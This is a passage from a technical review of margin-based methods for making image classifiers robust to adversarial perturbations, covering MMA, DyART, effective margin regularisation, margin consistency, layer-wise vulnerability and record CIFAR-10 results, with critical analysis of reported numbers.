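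Methods that act on the whole network have more evidence to support them. CURE, the curvature penalty, kept most of its robustness when Croce and Hein tested it. The wide network's accuracy fell from the 41.4% originally reported under PGD to 38.5% under AutoAttack. The 1-Lipschitz networks in *LiST* also withstood AutoAttack on up to 53% of images, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.5.

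### Training at the decision boundary

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, use adversarial examples to enlarge the input margin directly. MMA stands for max-margin adversarial. For each correctly classified image, the method runs PGD until the prediction changes and then searches back along the perturbation for the point where it first changed. The length of this shortened perturbation estimates the margin m(x). The objective is to reduce

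max(0, d_max − m(x))

for correctly classified images and the ordinary cross-entropy for the rest, where d_max is the target margin.

Ordinary adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit for every image. If that limit is 8/255, the attack goes past the boundary for an image with a margin of 2/255 but doesn't reach it for an image with a margin of 12/255. MMA instead trains on the first image at a distance of 2/255 and on the second at 12/255, as long as the target is larger than both. Ding and colleagues prove that training with a fixed limit below an image's margin raises a lower bound on that margin. When the limit is above the margin, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not change.

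Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which Yuancheng Xu and colleagues published in 2023, aims to deal with a further problem. Moving the boundary away from one image can move it closer to another, so the method gives priority to images with small margins. After a period of ordinary training, it adds the loss

(1/α) · exp(−α m(x)) if m(x) < γ, and 0 otherwise,

for each correctly classified image. It finds the nearest boundary point with FAB. To avoid a separate gradient for each rival class, it replaces the highest rival score with a smooth version, (1/β) · log Σ_{j≠y} exp(βf_j). This is never lower than the highest rival score, so the resulting "soft" boundary lies slightly closer to the image than the real one.

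The most important part of DyART is how it updates the weights. Let φ be the output margin and x̂ the nearest boundary point, so that φ(x̂) = 0. If a small change to the weights raises φ at x̂ by a small amount, the boundary retreats by that amount divided by the slope of φ there. The gradient of the margin with respect to the weights θ is therefore

∇_θ m(x) = ∇_θ φ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖_q,

with q chosen to match the distance measure, as in the loss of Elsayed and colleagues. MMA also trains at the boundary, but only approximates the factor that scales each image's gradient.

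Suppose a network has φ(x) = s(4 − x²) and an image lies at x = 1. The boundary is at x = 2 for every positive s. At the image, φ = 3s, so the shortcut of Elsayed and colleagues, which holds the slope constant, gives a gradient that favours raising s even though this doesn't move the boundary. At the boundary, φ is zero for every s, so DyART's gradient with respect to s is zero, and its training signal comes only from changes that move the boundary. Raising s also produces the large scores that mask gradients.

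Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, list a public MMA network, a wide ResNet with 28 layers, with 84.36% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 41.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The robust accuracy originally reported was 47.18%. Liu and Chan (2022), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization*, note that MMA does worse than ordinary PGD training under AutoAttack, so choosing a separate perturbation size for each image did not improve robustness there.

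The DyART network had 93.69% clean and 63.89% robust accuracy. Xu and colleagues evaluated the method with AutoAttack from the start, so its accuracy showed no similar drop. They also trained on ten million generated images, which probably account for much of the difference from MMA. Two other networks in the list with the same architecture reached 67.3% and 67.7% robust accuracy without an explicit margin objective.

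### Which components produce the robustness

DyART differs from the loss of Elsayed and colleagues in several ways. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), of North-West University in South Africa, added DyART's components to the simpler loss to find out which ones matter, and reported the results in *Does simple trump complex?* They trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 without generated images and required a margin only at the input, so the study does not test margins at hidden layers. For each method, the table gives the version with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE at ε = 8/255. "Burn-in" is the initial period of ordinary training, and λ is the weight of the margin loss.

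| Training | Clean | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Large-margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential loss, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| With FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
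| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

AutoAttack fooled the network on almost every image, although its 49.26% accuracy under APGD-CE made it look more robust than the DyART network. APGD-CE is one of AutoAttack's four components, so the other three must have found the perturbations it missed. Gradient masking would produce this pattern. The likely cause is the shortcut in the simple loss, which pushes the scores up without necessarily moving the boundary, and a weight of 1,000 pushes them harder. The DyART network's accuracies under APGD-CE and AutoAttack differ by only 0.28 points.

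Brooks and colleagues conclude that burn-in and a heavier penalty on small margins both help. Their evidence comes almost entirely from gains under APGD-CE, and the AutoAttack results show that these gains were not real protection.

The case for the exponential loss is weak even under APGD-CE. It made no improvement at λ = 25, and the improvement came when λ was raised fortyfold. The original hinge was never tried above λ = 25, although that was the best value in its search. With DyART's published settings of α = 3 and γ = 16/255, the exponential also barely favours small margins. Its slope falls from 1 at a margin of zero to 0.83 at the cut-off, so an image on the boundary gets only about 1.2 times as much weight as one at the cut-off.

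More accurate distances did not help either. Replacing the linear estimate with FAB, which takes far more computation, lowered accuracy under APGD-CE and left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero.

Brooks and colleagues attribute DyART's robustness, by elimination, to its exact gradient of the margin. The theory supports this, but they did not test adding only that gradient to the simple loss, so it may work only in combination with the other components. The gradient is also not sufficient in every configuration, since the DyART network with the highest clean accuracy, 84.89%, had 18.77% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack. The robust version's clean accuracy was 16 points lower than that of ordinary training.

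These results count against the loss proposed by Elsayed and colleagues, at least when it is applied at the input. The hidden-layer version uses the same shortcut, so there is little reason to expect it to do better, but nobody appears to have tested it with AutoAttack.

### Margins in the main directions of the data

The same group had found that a "constrained margin" predicts how well a network classifies new images, although the ordinary input margin does not. The constrained margin is the distance to the boundary when the input can be perturbed only in directions in which the data vary a lot. An obvious next step was to enlarge this margin during training.

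Brooks (2025), in *Margin-based regularization for deep neural networks*, maximised constrained margins using both the simple loss and DyART, but this improved neither generalisation nor adversarial robustness. Constrained margins may therefore predict good performance among existing networks without causing it.

The geometry suggests one reason for the failure on robustness. Suppose the boundary is flat and lies at distance d, and let n be the unit vector perpendicular to it. If only a fraction c of n's length lies within the permitted directions, the constrained margin is d/c. With d = 1 and c = 0.5, this margin is 2. Training can raise it to 10 by tilting the boundary until c = 0.1, but the true distance stays at 1, so an attacker who can also use the other directions can still reach the boundary with a perturbation of size 1.

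### Effective margin regularisation

Liu and Chan observe that cross-entropy falls when the scores grow, even if the boundary doesn't move. Their "effective margin" is the linear estimate that Elsayed and colleagues use, computed with the Euclidean norm for the closest rival class. Liu and Chan describe it as the actual distance to the boundary, but for a ReLU network that holds only within the linear region around the image.

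In its basic form, effective margin regularisation (EMR) penalises the sum over classes of ‖∇f_j‖², which is the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian. It is therefore the same as the Jacobian penalty, but with a clearer explanation of why it should help. On a small fully connected MNIST network, EMR raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.1 from 24.4% to 87.6%, compared with 92.6% for adversarial training. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it reached only 16.4% at ε = 0.031, about half the accuracy of adversarial training, and clean accuracy fell by more than ten points.

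The penalty raised the average effective margin in the MNIST network from 1.11 to 4.41 on training images, but only from 1.12 to 2.24 on test images. It is applied only at the training images, and about two-thirds of the increase there did not carry over to the test images.

For larger networks, Liu and Chan replace the separate gradients with a single one. They penalise ‖∇ Σ_j p_j f_j‖², where the weights p_j come from a softmax of the scores and count as constants. Opposing gradients can cancel in this sum. If two classes have equal weights and score gradients of (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the weighted gradient is zero, although the difference between the scores has a slope of 6 and the full penalty would be 18.

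They added this version to adversarial training of a 34-layer wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The table also includes three competing methods and TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between predictions for clean and perturbed images. Hypersphere embedding normalises the last layer's features and weights, and MAIL gives more weight to images with a small difference between class probabilities. All attacks used ε = 8/255.

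| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.35% | 52.30% | 50.31% |
| With input-gradient penalty | 87.49% | 52.42% | 50.42% |
| With hypersphere embedding | 84.53% | 59.80% | 51.88% |
| With MAIL | 86.96% | 54.53% | 45.07% |
| With EMR | 85.74% | 54.62% | 52.20% |
| TRADES | 82.95% | 56.17% | 52.19% |
| TRADES with EMR | 83.03% | 56.89% | 52.73% |

Under AutoAttack, EMR improved PGD training by 1.9 points and TRADES by 0.5. Liu and Chan also searched over weight decay for the baselines, so poor tuning there does not explain the gains. The gains are still small, and they do not report how much results vary between training runs.

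The table also shows that even 100 steps of PGD can overestimate robustness. Hypersphere embedding looks by far the best under PGD, but it loses almost eight points under AutoAttack and falls behind EMR. MAIL loses more than nine points, while plain PGD training loses two.

### When the output margin is a useful guide

A large output margin reveals little about an input's distance to the boundary (its input margin) in an ordinary network, but is much more informative after adversarial training. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network margin-consistent if ranking images by output margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. They measured this for 32 robustly trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, estimating each input margin using FAB with no limit on perturbation size.

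Kendall's rank correlation is the share of image pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks. A value of 0.75 means the rankings agree on 87.5% of pairs. The correlation did not depend on how robust the network was overall.

This lets one flag vulnerable images with a single forward pass. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the images whose classification an attack at ε = 8/255 can change, those 30 networks wrongly flag between 12% and 33% of the other images. The method has no formal guarantee, and Ngnawé and colleagues leave open how well it works against inputs designed to evade it.

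The exceptions are MMA and DyART, the two networks trained explicitly for a large input margin. Their correlations were 0.28 and 0.43, and the same threshold wrongly flagged about 83% of robust images. Both methods treat images differently according to their margins, which may be why the correlations are low, but the study does not test this. The hidden features still contain much of the information about the input margin, since a small network trained to estimate it from them raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

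The proposed explanation fits the guarantee d/K. If the layers up to the last hidden one stretch distances towards the boundary by roughly the same factor for every image, a larger hidden margin means a larger input margin. A Lipschitz limit alone does not ensure this, because it caps the stretching without making it uniform. Two images with input margins of 1 and 2 could have hidden margins of 0.9 and 0.1, even in a network that never stretches distances.

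### Where in the network vulnerability arises

Penalising chosen layers makes most sense if some layers contribute more than others to a network's vulnerability to attack, but it is hard to determine which ones do. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, build on an earlier method that treats the first few layers as a feature extractor. That method measures how far one must move two images of different classes before the extractor gives them identical features, at which point no later layer can distinguish them.

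For example, an extractor that keeps only the first coordinate of a two-dimensional point can make well-separated points easy to confuse. The points (0, 0) and (0.1, 1) are about 1 apart, but moving each by 0.05 towards the other along the first coordinate gives them the same features.

An extractor that never maps two inputs to the same features counts as perfectly robust, even if it maps them very close together, because a later layer could in principle separate them again. The middle layers of convolutional networks usually have more dimensions than the image, so the method is uninformative for them. Wang and Cullina solve this by projecting the features onto a smaller number of random directions before looking for collisions. A layer then scores badly if it leaves the classes close together in most directions.

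Other work points to different layers because it measures different things. *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness* adversarially trains only part of a network and finds that every layer contributes to robustness, but earlier layers contribute more. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* finds that the early and intermediate representations of attacked images in a 152-layer ResNet still mostly match the original class.

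The two findings are compatible if a small disturbance grows with depth and changes the predicted class only near the last layer. Preventing the growth in early layers would then help most, even though the mistake appears late. *Piercing Through Adversarial Defenses with Latent Features* (2021) reported that, after an attack on an intermediate layer, the features of clean and attacked images moved further apart in deeper layers. The ResNet study fits this explanation less well, because attacks on one intermediate layer had little effect on classification from the others.

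### Weighting the layers during adversarial training

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, try to find the vulnerable layers and protect them during training. Their method, LARAR, scores each hidden layer by how far an attack moves its representation relative to the representation's length:

V_ℓ = average of ‖h_ℓ(x′) − h_ℓ(x)‖ / ‖h_ℓ(x)‖,

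where x′ is the attacked input. It adds 0.3 · Σ_ℓ w_ℓ V_ℓ to an adversarial-training loss and learns the layer weights w_ℓ along with the rest of the network. Other terms train a small classifier at each hidden layer, align the loss gradients for clean and attacked inputs, and keep the last hidden representation steady.

The task is to separate malicious network traffic from normal traffic in a dataset called UNSW-NB15. The network has two hidden layers.

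| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial training | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

LARAR beats the baseline under every attack, but all the attacked networks do worse than a program that always gives the more common of the two classes. Such a program would be right at least half the time under any attack.

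The PGD test is also weak. It takes ten steps of 0.01 with a limit of 0.3, so it can move each feature at most 0.1 from its random start. This probably explains why both adversarially trained networks did better under PGD than under FGSM, which should be the easier attack to withstand.

The learned weights undermine the central idea. Training minimises the total loss, and since V_ℓ is positive, the simplest way to lower the penalty is to lower w_ℓ. Both weights started at 1 and ended near −19. Once a weight is negative, making that layer more vulnerable lowers the penalty. Nasir and colleagues interpret the first layer's slightly lower weight as stronger protection, but a more negative weight encourages greater vulnerability in that layer.

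The final weights mostly reflect the length of training. The Adam optimiser moves a parameter by about its learning rate, here 0.001, at each step whenever the gradient keeps the same sign. Twenty passes through 65,865 examples in batches of 64 make about 20,600 steps, which would take a weight from 1 to about −19.6. The weight would have crossed zero near the end of the first pass, turning the penalty into a reward. The vulnerability scores still fell during training, presumably because of the other terms. Fixing the sum of the weights and letting them rise for vulnerable layers would test the idea properly.

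### The best results so far

The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from very large-scale adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) reports 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, about three points above the previous record, and 93.68% clean accuracy. The network is a 94-layer wide ResNet trained with 300 million generated images, or 6,000 for every image in the original training set.

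The record appears to have held. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the network first on RobustBench, and in October 2026 Brau and colleagues cited its result, rounded to 74%, as the state of the art. This accuracy is not certified, and it is not directly comparable with the certified accuracies of 1-Lipschitz networks, which apply to much smaller perturbations.

Further progress by the same route appears to require far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how robust accuracy depends on network size, the amount and quality of generated data, and computation, and found that it levels off. Brau and colleagues report that the plateau is at about 90% and that reaching it would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record network used.

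Some of the remaining errors may be due to the attacked images rather than the network. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that the record network misclassified, and the people got many of them wrong too. A change of 8/255 per colour value can evidently alter a 32-by-32-pixel picture enough that its original label no longer fits.
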